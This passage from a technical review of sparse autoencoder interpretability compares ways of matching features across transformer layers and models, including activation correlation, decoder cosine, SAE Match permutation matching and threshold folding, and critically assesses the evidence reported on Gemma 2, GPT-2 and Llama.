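Ten million tokens is a small sample for a rare feature, because a feature that is active on one token in a million has only about ten activations. If two such features share one active token, their correlation is about 0.1, and each further shared token adds about another 0.1. Two features that are each active only once, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. Rare features also tend to be active several times in the same unusual document, so one web page could give two unrelated features a high correlation. This makes coincidences more likely than they would be if tokens were independent.

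Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if the two features are active together fewer than about ten times. Between layers 4 and 5, they found that at least 96% of feature pairs were active together ten or fewer times with 2 million tokens, and 86% with 10 million.

The 86% overstates the problem for matching because it includes unrelated pairs as well as related pairs that are too rare to score reliably, and only the related pairs are a problem. Most pairs of features are unrelated and should rarely be active together, however large the sample. The fall from 96% is also partly due to the larger sample, since a pair with three co-activations in 2 million tokens will have about fifteen in 10 million.

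Balcells and colleagues recomputed the Pearson correlations with 100 million tokens to see whether a larger sample would change the results. The mean absolute difference between the two sets of scores was 0.00019. The two sets also agreed on 97.7% of the undefined entries, which mark pairs that were never active together. The researchers concluded that 10 million tokens were enough.

The check shows that the table of scores as a whole is stable, but it gives little evidence about the best matches. Two adjacent layers have 604 million feature pairs but only 24,576 upstream features, so a change of 0.5 in the score of every upstream feature's best match would add only about 0.00002 to the mean difference over all pairs. A mean difference of 0.00019 is therefore compatible with large changes in the scores that matching depends on. A better test would count how many features keep the same best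 match in the larger sample, with a separate count for rare features. The check also covered only Pearson correlation, not the three scores that use the 20% rule.

Ognev and colleagues found that small samples can be badly misleading about which features two models share. They trained a single dictionary for four language models and classified its features by which models used them on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the features that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 positions, only 22% still did in a sample of 100,000. Another 36% were shared, and the remaining 42% fell below the usage cutoff in every model. When correlating features from separately trained autoencoders, they required both features to be active at least ten times. This excludes the rarest features, but the correlation for a feature with only ten activations is still very imprecise.

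The choice of text matters as well as the amount, because a feature for Python code can't be matched on a sample of novels. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which defines activation similarity in the same way, notes that the score depends on the evaluation data.

### Changes of scale and rotations

Like decoder cosine, correlation ignores scale. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose it for this reason in *Convergent Learning*, an early study that matched the units of separately trained image classifiers. If every activation of a downstream feature doubles, the numerator and denominator of the formula both double, so $r$ stays the same. The other three scores don't change either, because the 20% threshold also doubles. Ignoring scale is useful in a transformer because the residual stream tends to grow with depth.

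The advantage of correlation over decoder cosine is that rotation doesn't affect it. Suppose that the whole downstream space turns by a rotation $R$, so that the hidden state $h'$ becomes $Rh'$ and feature $j$'s encoder direction $e'_j$ becomes $Re'_j$. Rotations preserve dot products, so

$$(Re'_j) \cdot (Rh') = e'_j \cdot h'.$$

The feature's pre-activation is unchanged, and so is its correlation with every upstream feature, but its decoder cosine with an upstream feature could fall from 1 to 0. Correlation should therefore have its greatest advantage over decoder cosine in early layers, where the representation appears to rotate most. Correlation also works when the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, so it could compare Gemma Scope's attention features with its residual-stream features, which decoder cosine cannot do.

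Rotation is a much bigger obstacle between separately trained models. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes an experiment with two transformers that had the same architecture and task but different random initialisations. An autoencoder trained on the first model reconstructed the second model's activations worse than predicting their mean would have. The post attributes this to a rotation between the two models' activation spaces.

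Correlation can still fall when two features differ only in their thresholds. Suppose an upstream feature has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four of ten tokens and zero on the other six. A downstream feature represents the same thing at the same scale but has a threshold of 2.5, so its activations are 0, 0, 3 and 4 on those four tokens and zero on the rest. Their Pearson correlation is 0.90. Their Jaccard similarity is only 0.50, because the upstream feature is active on four tokens and the downstream feature on two of them.

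### Features that merely occur together

A correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but not why. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated mechanisms could in principle activate both features, though they think it more plausible that the upstream feature causes the downstream one to activate.

Correlation can easily produce a misleading match when another upstream feature is correlated with the true source. Suppose upstream feature A is the source of downstream feature D and has a correlation of 0.95 with it. If upstream feature B has a correlation of 0.95 with A, its correlation with D must be at least 0.80, even if B plays no part in activating D. In a dictionary with many related features, several such features may therefore correlate highly with D, and noise could rank one of them above A.

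Punctuation can also produce misleading matches, because attention can gather information about a whole sentence at its final token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that are both most active on exclamation marks. One might be responding to names earlier in the sentence and the other to food. If most exclamatory sentences in a small sample mentioned both, the two features would look like a match, though more varied text should separate them.

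### Does correlation track causal effect?

Balcells and colleagues tested their scores by removing (ablating) an upstream feature and measuring the change in a downstream one. They sorted feature pairs into ten bins by score, for example with Pearson correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 in one bin. They drew ten pairs from each bin for each of the 11 pairs of layers, or about 1,100 pairs for each of the four scores.

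For each pair of upstream and downstream features, a batch of text was run through the model twice. The first run recorded the downstream activations and the upstream autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to capture. In the second run, the upstream feature was set to zero, the remaining features were decoded, and the recorded error was added back. Without that last step, the downstream feature might have changed because the upstream autoencoder is imperfect. The effect was the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature's activation.

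The average effect rose with all four scores, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues describe the scores as "at least weak indicators of the true causal effect" and advise readers to treat their graph of features as mainly correlational. They plotted the effects but did not quantify the strength of the relationship, so it is unclear how much a correlation of 0.9 should raise confidence that one feature causally affects another.

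The test may understate the relationship, because a sibling of the removed feature can keep the downstream feature active, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure also measures the effect in raw activations, and maximum activations differ widely between features. Completely deactivating a weak feature could therefore count as a smaller effect than slightly reducing the activation of a strong one. Dividing each effect by the downstream feature's usual activation would allow a fairer comparison with correlation, which ignores scale.

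### High scores with unlike descriptions

Balcells and colleagues also compared their scores with short descriptions of the features, which GPT-3.5 had written from the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. The following examples, slightly shortened, come from their random sample:

| Pearson correlation | Upstream feature | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | Various aspects of development | Personal or professional growth |
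| 0.976 | People's names | The name "Don" |
| 0.757 | Technical terms from various fields | Musical instruments and genres |
| 0.709 | The surname "Mul" | The city of Varanasi |
| 0.208 | Technology-related terms | Digital technologies, tools and platforms |

The descriptions in the last row are much more alike than those in the two rows above it. Two features can share a broad topic but activate on mostly different tokens, so features with a low correlation may still have related meanings.

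If two features correlate highly but have different descriptions, either the match or one of the descriptions could be wrong. When Balcells and colleagues looked at the tokens, they often found that the description was wrong. GPT-3.5 had described one layer 0 feature as relating to a geographical location, but the feature detects the letters "ria", and its correlation with a layer 1 feature for "ria" was 0.992. A layer 3 feature described as "names followed by a country or position" detects "aur", and its correlation with a layer 4 feature for "aur" was 0.9976. The researchers suggest that correlations could help to find such errors. But they published only three examples, all chosen because the descriptions were inaccurate, so the examples don't show how often a high correlation is misleading.

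Errors in the feature descriptions also affect the correlation cutoff that Balcells and colleagues chose for treating two features as the same. An experimenter started at 0.5, judged from the descriptions whether random pairs near the current cutoff meant the same thing, and moved the cutoff up or down until it settled at about 0.95. A wrong description can make two equivalent features look different, which would push the cutoff too high.

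A cutoff of 0.95 probably also favours simple features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched features between Pythia-160M and Mamba, a language model of similar size that is not a transformer. Correlations close to 1 were mostly between features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Matches between more complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features might respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, so a higher correlation did not necessarily mean a closer match in meaning. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler tended to have higher correlations, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

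If the same pattern holds between adjacent layers, an abstract feature could persist from one layer to the next and still miss the cutoff, which would inflate the shares of features that seem to appear and disappear. To avoid relying on exact token overlap, Cao and colleagues use optimal transport to compare the contexts in which features are active.

### Matching features between models

Matching by correlation began as a way to compare different networks, and most later work on autoencoder features has used it for the same purpose. Li and colleagues paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart in another network, and also tried a one-to-one assignment. When they repeated the one-to-one matching with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same. This is some evidence that Pearson correlation is adequate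 for matching, although image classifier units are less sparse than autoencoder features.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses a greedy one-to-one rule, which repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pair of unmatched features. With the invented scores from the first section, this rule would pair U1 with D1, U3 with D2 and U2 with D3, for a total score of 1.65, compared with 1.70 for permutation matching.

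Different models' tokenizers can split the same text into different tokens, which makes it hard to line up the models' activations. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only models with the same tokenizer. Ognev and colleagues instead divided the text into stretches that end at a token boundary in every model. Adjacent layers of one model always share the same tokens, so their activations already line up.

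Lan and colleagues expected many features to have no real counterpart in the other model, so they removed doubtful pairs with four filters:

- They dropped features whose five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
- They kept a pair only if the two features shared at least one word among their five strongest tokens.
- They dropped pairs in which several features had the same counterpart.
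- They dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

Usually about 20% of the pairs remained after filtering. The punctuation filter was tested on two autoencoders trained on the same small model from different random seeds. It raised the alignment between matched decoder directions, measured after allowing for rotation, from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left the alignment at 0.73. The filters seem to remove bad matches, but the results then describe only the fifth of the pairs that are easiest to match. The main experiments also used only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would have been active only two or three times.

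The scores depend heavily on which models are compared. Wang and colleagues, who used 1 million tokens, found an average best correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. Ognev and colleagues found a median of only about 0.43 between separately trained autoencoders for four newer models with about a billion parameters each. Differences in setup could explain much of the gap. Pythia and Mamba had the same tokenizer and training data, and Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba for each match, whereas the four newer models had different tokenizers and Ognev and colleagues compared only one layer of each.

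Both studies also measured how well features match when only the autoencoder's random seed changes. The average best correlation was 0.81 for Pythia, and the median was 0.77 for Qwen3, one of the four newer models. Many features would therefore fall below a cutoff of 0.95 even against a retrained autoencoder for the same model. Balcells and colleagues reported no such baseline for GPT-2 small, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch between its layers comes from randomness in training.

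## One-to-one permutation matching and threshold folding

Like decoder cosine, SAE Match compares the weights of two autoencoders, but it pairs all their features at once. Balagansky and colleagues based it on two hypotheses: that most features stay the same as the residual stream passes through the model, and that the same feature has the same direction at different layers. If both were exactly true, the downstream decoder matrix would be the upstream one with its columns reordered. They can only be roughly true, so SAE Match searches for the reordering that minimizes the total difference between the two sets of weights.

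### From squared error to an assignment problem

Let the permutation $\pi$ pair upstream feature $i$ with downstream feature $\pi(i)$. The total squared error between the paired decoder directions is

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Only the third sum on the right depends on the permutation $\pi$. The first does not involve $\pi$, and the second adds up the squared lengths of all the downstream directions, which $\pi$ only reorders. The permutation with the smallest squared error therefore also has the largest total inner product. When every direction has length 1, the inner products are cosines and each pair's squared error is 2 minus twice its cosine, so SAE Match becomes permutation matching with decoder cosine as the score.

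The argument depends on the matching being one-to-one. Nearest-neighbour matching can pick some downstream features several times and others never, so the second sum would change with the pairing whenever the directions differed in length. The argument also depends on the squares, which Balagansky and colleagues omit from their printed formula but Laptev and colleagues include in their version.

SAE Match can use the encoder as well. Let $e_i$ and $b_i$ be the upstream feature's encoder direction and encoder bias, and $e'_j$ and $b'_j$ those of the downstream feature. One permutation reorders all of a feature's weights together, so the squared errors add up and the score becomes

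$$S_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j + e_i \cdot e'_j + b_i b'_j.$$

The decoder bias belongs to no particular feature and cannot affect the pairing.

The number of permutations of a 16,384-feature dictionary has about 62,000 digits. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is the linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve exactly without trying every permutation. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, SAE Match uses one of these, the Hungarian algorithm. That paper's own comparisons of autoencoders used an assignment solver from SciPy, a Python library. In the worst case, the running time of such solvers grows with the cube of the number of features, whereas nearest-neighbour matching takes only one pass through the table of scores.

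### Where the method comes from

Balagansky and colleagues adapted the method from research on merging neural networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wanted to average the weights of two networks that had learned the same task from different random initialisations. The order of a network's hidden units is as arbitrary as the order of an autoencoder's features, so averaging the weights directly would mix unrelated units. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore first reordered one network's units to match the other's, using either activations on the training data or the weights alone. Matching by weights needed no data, was much faster, and was surprisingly competitive with matching by activations.

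In a network with several hidden layers, the permutations depend on one another because reordering one layer's units changes the weights both into and out of that layer. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of permutations is NP-hard, so they instead improved one layer at a time until nothing changed. A sparse autoencoder has only one hidden layer, and SAE Match assumes that the residual stream it reads and reconstructs has the same coordinates at both transformer layers. Solving a single assignment problem therefore gives the best permutation exactly.

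The analogy to *Git Re-Basin* is imperfect because its networks perform the same task, whereas autoencoders at adjacent layers reconstruct different hidden states. In both cases, the solver returns the best available permutation, even if it is a poor match.

### An example in the plane

Take two upstream features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with decoder directions at 35 and 90 degrees in a plane, and two downstream features, $b_1$ and $b_2$, at 60 and 0 degrees. All four directions have length 1, and their cosines are:

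| | $b_1$ (60°) | $b_2$ (0°) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (35°) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| $a_2$ (90°) | 0.87 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from upstream sends both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$. Permutation matching instead pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because this gives a total cosine similarity of 0.82 + 0.87 = 1.69, compared with 0.91 for pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. The partner assigned to $a_1$ is only 10 degrees further away than its nearest neighbour, while $a_2$ gets a partner at 30 degrees instead of 90. But if $b_1$ continued both upstream features, the permutation would represent a merge as two separate matches.

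In real dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching may seldom disagree about which features have a good match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used nearest-neighbour matching to compare autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. In a check using one-to-one matching, 97.8% of the features that either rule matched were matched by both. The comparison was within one layer and covers only features above the cutoff.

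### Folding the threshold into the weights

Balagansky and colleagues wanted the matching to use the information about scale in JumpReLU thresholds. Their solution, folding, divides each feature's encoder direction and bias by its threshold $\theta_i$, multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and sets the threshold itself to 1:

$$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde b_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde d_i = \theta_i d_i, \qquad \tilde\theta_i = 1.$$

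To see that the output stays the same, let $p_i = e_i \cdot h + b_i$ be the feature's original pre-activation. After folding, its pre-activation is $p_i/\theta_i$. Because $\theta_i$ is positive, $p_i/\theta_i$ exceeds 1 exactly when $p_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, so the same features are active as before. An active feature originally contributed $p_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. It now contributes

$$\frac{p_i}{\theta_i}\,(\theta_i d_i) = p_i d_i.$$

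Folding changes neither the features' contributions nor the decoder bias, so the autoencoder's output stays the same. For example, a feature with a threshold of 4 and a pre-activation of 6 contributes $6d_i$. Folding divides the pre-activation by 4, giving 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1. It also multiplies the decoder direction by 4, so the contribution is still $1.5 \times 4d_i = 6d_i$. If the pre-activation is 3, the feature is inactive before folding (3 is less than 4) and after it (0.75 is less than 1).

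In matrix form, the encoder has one row per feature and the decoder one column per feature, so the two diagonal matrices go on opposite sides:

$$\tilde W_{\mathrm{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad \tilde W_{\mathrm{dec}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta).$$

Balagansky and colleagues print the encoder formula with the diagonal matrix on the right, where it scales columns. This is correct for an encoder in transposed form, with one column per feature. For an encoder with $F$ rows and $d$ columns, the product is undefined because the diagonal matrix has $F$ rows, so the diagonal matrix has to be on the left, where it scales rows.

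*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* points out that scaling a ReLU unit's input up and its output down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, and that holding decoder columns to length 1 fixes this factor. The same scaling works for JumpReLU if the threshold is scaled along with the input. Folding replaces the unit-length constraint used in training by rescaling each feature to have a threshold of 1, so the decoder columns differ in length.

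### How folding changes the choice of pairs

With decoder columns that originally had length 1, the inner product of two folded decoder directions is

$$\tilde d_i \cdot \tilde d'_j = \theta_i\,\theta'_j \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

Folded matching on the decoder alone therefore maximises a weighted sum of cosine similarities between matched features. Each pair's weight is the product of its two thresholds, so pairs of high-threshold features count for much more than pairs of low-threshold ones.

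This can reverse the result of the example. Give $a_1$ and $b_1$ thresholds of 10, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ thresholds of 1. The score of $a_1$ and $b_1$ is now 100 × 0.91, or about 91, while $a_1$ and $b_2$ score 8.2, $a_2$ and $b_1$ score 8.7, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ still score 0. The totals and squared errors of the two possible pairings are:

| Pairing | Total cosine | Squared error | Folded total | Folded squared error |
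|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_2$–$b_2$ | 0.91 | 2.19 | 90.6 | 20.7 |
| $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_1$ | 1.69 | 0.63 | 16.9 | 168.3 |

Folded matching chooses the first row, which pairs $a_2$ with the perpendicular $b_2$. When $a_2$ and $b_2$ have thresholds of 1, the result flips once the other two thresholds exceed about 1.86, so they don't need to be as high as 10.

Preferring high-threshold pairs could be sensible. If strongly activating features contribute most to the hidden state, mismatching them harms reconstruction most. But this preference makes the method less accurate for tracing $a_2$, because it gives up an accurate match for a low-threshold feature to improve the match for a high-threshold one.

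The weighting also makes the squared error of individual pairs hard to interpret. For decoder directions, it is

$$\lVert \tilde d_i - \tilde d'_j \rVert^2 = (\theta_i - \theta'_j)^2 + 2\,\theta_i\theta'_j\,(1 - \cos(d_i, d'_j)).$$

In the example, $a_1$ and $b_1$ are 25 degrees apart and have a folded error of 18.7, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular and have a folded error of 2. A low folded error can therefore mean that two features point the same way, or only that both have low thresholds.

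### Growing hidden states are not the reason

Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold and the norm of the residual stream's hidden states both rise from layer to layer. They hypothesised that folding improves matching by putting decoder weights on the same scale as the hidden states.

The way Google trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders makes such a rise likely. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) divided the activations at each site by a fixed number $c$, so that their mean squared length was 1, and rescaled the autoencoder's weights after training to accept the original activations. During training, a feature is active when $e_i \cdot (h/c) + b_i$ exceeds its threshold $\theta_i$. Multiplying by $c$ gives the same condition for the original hidden state, $e_i \cdot h + c\,b_i > c\,\theta_i$. If the encoder and decoder directions stay as they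 are, the rescaling therefore multiplies every threshold and encoder bias by $c$, and $c$ is larger at layers with longer hidden states.

Multiplying all of a layer's thresholds by the same factor does not change which permutation decoder-only matching selects. If every downstream threshold doubles, every folded score doubles, and so does every permutation's total. Folding can change decoder-only matches only because thresholds differ within a layer. In Gemma Scope, all thresholds start training at 0.001, so any such differences, apart from the common factor $c$, come from training.

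The shared factor $c$ matters when matching on all the weights, because it changes how much each kind of weight counts. Without folding, $c$ scales up the biases but not the decoder directions, so the product $b_i b'_j$ could be much larger than the decoder cosine, which is at most 1. Folding divides the biases by the thresholds, which cancels $c$. If the thresholds are mostly above 1, folding also shrinks the encoder term and enlarges the decoder term. This seems to be the case in Gemma Scope, where Balagansky and colleagues found that folding lowered the encoder's error and raised the decoder's. After folding, a match on all the weights may therefore depend mainly on the decoder.

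### Autoencoders without thresholds

TopK autoencoders have no per-feature thresholds to fold, so a fixed scale for each feature has to come from another source. The cutoff for being among the $K$ largest depends on the other features' pre-activations, so it changes from token to token, and it is the same for every feature on a given token.

For a TopK autoencoder, the natural replacement for a folded threshold is the feature's average activation when it is active. Laptev and colleagues use folded thresholds as information about features' typical activation levels, which this average measures directly. Computing it requires running text through the model, however, so the method would no longer be data-free.

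The rescaling also has to come after TopK selects features. With $K = 2$ and the pre-activations from the first section, 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.0, TopK keeps the first two features. Dividing the first feature's encoder weights by 10 would reduce its pre-activation to 0.2, and TopK would keep the second and third features instead. JumpReLU avoids this problem if its threshold is divided by the same number, but TopK has no per-feature threshold to adjust. A safe version leaves the encoder unchanged and divides each selected activation by its feature's scale before passing it to the folded decoder.

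Another option is to convert the autoencoder to JumpReLU after training, as Llama Scope did, and fold the thresholds. This helps with matching only if the conversion gives different features different thresholds. If the whole layer shares one threshold, folding would not change any decoder-only matches.

### Tests on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's residual-stream autoencoders. Where possible, they chose versions with about 70 active features per token. Their main experiments matched features using encoder weights, decoder weights and encoder biases together.

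They also compared this combined version with matching on the encoder or decoder alone for layers 19 and 20, using the matching score, which is the probability that matched features are active together. Decoder-only matching did about as well as the combined version, and encoder-only matching did poorly. If the decoder dominates the combined score after folding, we would expect decoder-only and combined matching to perform similarly. The encoder's poor result fits the point from the section on cosine similarity that encoder directions also have to avoid interference from the rest of their own dictionary, which differs from layer to layer.

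The comparison of squared errors looks like the most direct evidence for folding, but it can't show that folding gives better matches, because the experiment measured all the errors in folded weights. Pairing features by index gave a high error, unfolded matching a lower one and folded matching the lowest. Folded matching minimises exactly this quantity, so no other permutation could have had a lower total, whether or not its matches were better. The table for the planar example shows that error in folded weights can be misleading. The pairing that leaves $a_2$ with a perpendicular partner has about an eighth of the other pairing's error in folded weights, but more than three times as much in unfolded weights. The experiment does show that folding changes some of the matches, since identical permutations would have had identical errors.

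In a second test, GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of two matched features from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues autoencoder features, and labelled their meanings "same", "maybe" or "different". It judged about 1,600 pairs, drawn from 100 chains of matches spanning 16 layers. Balagansky and colleagues had started with the larger GPT-4o but switched because the results were much the same. Folded matching received more favourable labels than unfolded matching. This is better evidence than the squared error because folded matching doesn't optimise the judge's labels, but it is limited by the quality of the descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote.

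Feature pairs with a lower folded error were more likely to have similar descriptions, both in examples from layers 19 and 20 and in the judge's labels for three pairs of layers. The scale of the errors varied between layers, so the same error may indicate a good match in one layer and a poor match in another.

### Weak matches before layer 10

The judge labelled almost no SAE Match pairs "same" in the earliest layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The matching score followed a similar pattern but stayed above zero, so the early matches still predicted, to some extent, which features would be active.

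Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A short description usually covers only one of these, so two descriptions of the same feature could mention different things, and the judge would then label a correct match "different". This would explain why the labels were worse than the matching score.

The autoencoders differ in sparsity. The average number of active features per token is 102 at layer 0, then 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 at layers 1 to 5. A permutation maps each active feature to one downstream feature, so between layers 2 and 3 it would activate 141 features on average, where the layer 3 autoencoder normally has 59. Matches between autoencoders with more even sparsity reconstructed the early hidden states considerably better.

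However, unequal sparsity can't be the whole explanation. The averages stay between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, which is as even as anywhere in the model, but hardly any pairs were labelled "same" until layer 10. The experiment with more even autoencoders measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether the labels would have improved. Another possible explanation is rotation between layers, which seems to be strongest early in the model.

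The level of sparsity matters as well as its evenness. For layers 20 and 21, Balagansky and colleagues compared five pairs of autoencoders with different average numbers of active features per token. Matched features reconstructed the downstream hidden state best at about 70. With far fewer, the autoencoder captures too little of the hidden state. The researchers suggest that with more than about 100, it becomes harder to match all the active features correctly, and the mismatched ones push the reconstruction in the wrong direction. Language-modelling loss, however, kept improving as more features were active.

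### Composing permutations

Permutations are easy to chain. If $\pi_{AB}$ matches layer A with layer B, and $\pi_{BC}$ matches layer B with layer C, then feature $i$ at layer A corresponds to feature $\pi_{BC}(\pi_{AB}(i))$ at layer C. Balagansky and colleagues compared these chains with matching distant layers directly. They started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and scored the judge's labels from 1 for "different" to 3 for "same".

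Similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers. Chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct matches at greater distances.

Chaining helps to track directions that turn gradually, but every mistake carries over to all later layers. If each match had an independent 90% chance of being right, only 59% of chains would be entirely right after five steps. Chains fell behind at longer distances, which suggests that mistakes were a bigger problem than gradual turning in this part of the model.

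Chaining permutations also gives every feature at layer 10 a successor at layer 25, even if some of the matches in between are poor. Without a cutoff on match quality, the method can't show that a feature has disappeared.

### Skipping a layer

In one test, Balagansky and colleagues used the matches to replace part of the model. They encoded the hidden state at one layer, reordered the activations according to the permutation, and decoded them with the next layer's decoder. They then used the result as the next hidden state, skipping the computation in between. They ran the test on 100 samples each from OpenWebText (web pages), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and a collection of code.

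Folding has a second role here. Without it, an upstream activation $z_i$ goes directly to the matched downstream feature and contributes $z_i d'_{\pi(i)}$. With both autoencoders folded, the contribution becomes

$$\frac{\theta'_{\pi(i)}}{\theta_i}\, z_i\, d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

If the upstream feature has a threshold of 4 and an activation of 12, and its match has a threshold of 5, the match receives an activation of 15. A factor shared by all of a layer's thresholds does matter in this case, because it adjusts activations to the growing residual stream.

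From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way raised the model's prediction loss only slightly, and least on OpenWebText. The researchers also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the true next hidden state that the substitute captures. (Their printed formula gives the unexplained share, which must be subtracted from 1 to get the explained share.) Explained variance was also good in later layers and poor in early ones.

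But a simpler baseline without matching did as well or better. It encodes and decodes the upstream layer's hidden state with that layer's autoencoder and uses the result as the next hidden state, as if the skipped layer had changed nothing. Folded matching explained less variance than this baseline in the early layers and equaled it only in later ones. In the sparsity experiment on layers 20 and 21, folded matching also gave a higher loss.

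The test still provides evidence about the matches, because a random permutation would send activations to unrelated decoder directions and ruin the reconstruction. Many of the matched directions in later layers must therefore be close. The test provides less evidence about the skipped layer. When a hidden state barely changes between layers, any set of nearly parallel directions will reconstruct it well, even if some of the paired features differ in meaning.

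### Does folding improve the matches?

Laptev and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SAE Match, later tested the two roles of folding separately. They used the autoencoders for layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, again passing activations from the upstream encoder to the downstream decoder and measuring explained variance. They varied whether they found the permutation using folded or unfolded weights, and whether folding rescaled the activations.

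Folding helped to rescale activations but barely affected the search for the permutation, except when the search included the encoder biases. So for this pair of layers, differences between thresholds seem to have been too small to change many matches, unlike in the planar example.

The exception may reconcile this finding with the judge's preference for folded matches. Balagansky and colleagues included the encoder biases in their main experiments, and unfolded biases on the scale of the hidden states could easily distort the matching. In that case, folding would have improved the labels mostly by reducing the influence of the biases, and decoder-only matching without folding might have done just as well. They didn't report a comparison that would confirm this. Laptev and colleagues also tested only one pair of layers with one measure, and did not include the early layers, where matching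 is hardest.

In the same experiment, nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine explained more variance than any of the permutations. A folded variant that passed each feature's activation to its two best counterparts, weighted by their inner products, also beat the permutation baseline but did worse than the single nearest neighbour.

Part of this advantage is built into the matching rules. When a hidden state has changed little between layers, the best replacement for an upstream direction in rebuilding it is usually the closest downstream one. Nearest-neighbour matching always picks that direction, but a permutation sometimes can't. The result is therefore weak evidence about which rule finds the true successors of features, but it is evidence against using the one-to-one rule to pass activations between layers. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less compute.

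### One random seed for every layer

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, according to a private communication from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The paper concludes that SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this shared seed.

Some of the apparent persistence of features across layers in Gemma Scope could come from a shared starting point, if its autoencoders were initialized with the same seed. Lieberum and colleagues report that each decoder begins with random columns of length 1, the encoder begins as the decoder's transpose, every bias is zero and every threshold is 0.001. Residual-stream autoencoders of the same size have matrices of the same shape at every layer, so with a common seed, feature 100 at layer 12 and feature 100 at layer 13 would have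 begun as exactly the same feature. They would still resemble each other after training if it moved them only a little or moved both in the same way.

This is probably not the main reason for the matches, however, because matched features would then often have the same index. The available evidence, including the high error from pairing features by index, suggests that they don't. For example, the particle physics chain that Laptev and colleagues traced through Gemma Scope by decoder cosine similarity contains one residual-stream feature from each of the 26 layers, and all 26 have different indices. A common seed is unlikely to have made these features alike, because features with different indices started from independent random directions.

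This evidence is incomplete. The average error for pairing by index could be high even if a sizeable minority of features had kept their indices, and one chain, chosen because it was easy to interpret, can't represent a whole dictionary. Counting the features matched to the same index in the adjacent layer would settle much of the question. A random permutation leaves one feature on average at its original index, whatever the size of the dictionary, so a count in the hundreds or thousands would be a clear sign of the common seed. A more direct test would be to retrain one layer's autoencoder from a new seed and match it again. The matches would probably get worse, since many features fail to recur even when the layer stays the same, and the size of the drop would show how much the common seed had helped.

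If a common seed makes features at neighbouring layers more alike, the share of features that match will overstate how many the model itself carries forward. This matters less to someone who only wants to find related features in Gemma Scope, because two features that respond to the same thing are a useful match whatever made them alike.

Results for a second model partly address this objection. Balagansky and colleagues applied SAE Match to Llama 3.1 8B, measured loss and explained variance across its layers, and traced four example features from layer 10 to layer 28. They cite these results as evidence that the method is not limited to Gemma 2, but they don't identify the Llama autoencoders or describe how these were initialised. Llama Scope is the obvious candidate because it covers every layer of this model, but confirming its use would not establish whether its layers had different seeds.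 If they shared one, the Llama results would be open to the same objection. The Llama tests also omitted the language-model judge, so they provide less evidence than the Gemma tests that matched features have the same meaning.

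## Weights or data: how the criteria compare

Data-free matching takes far less computation than matching on data. For the GPT-2 small autoencoders, decoder cosine takes 768 multiplications per pair of features, one for each dimension of the hidden state. Correlation over 10 million tokens takes 10 million per pair, about 13,000 times as many, unless the program skips zero activations. Correlation also requires running the model and both autoencoders on all the text first, which takes more computation for larger models. The computation needed to compare decoders depends only on the number of features and the width of the hidden state.

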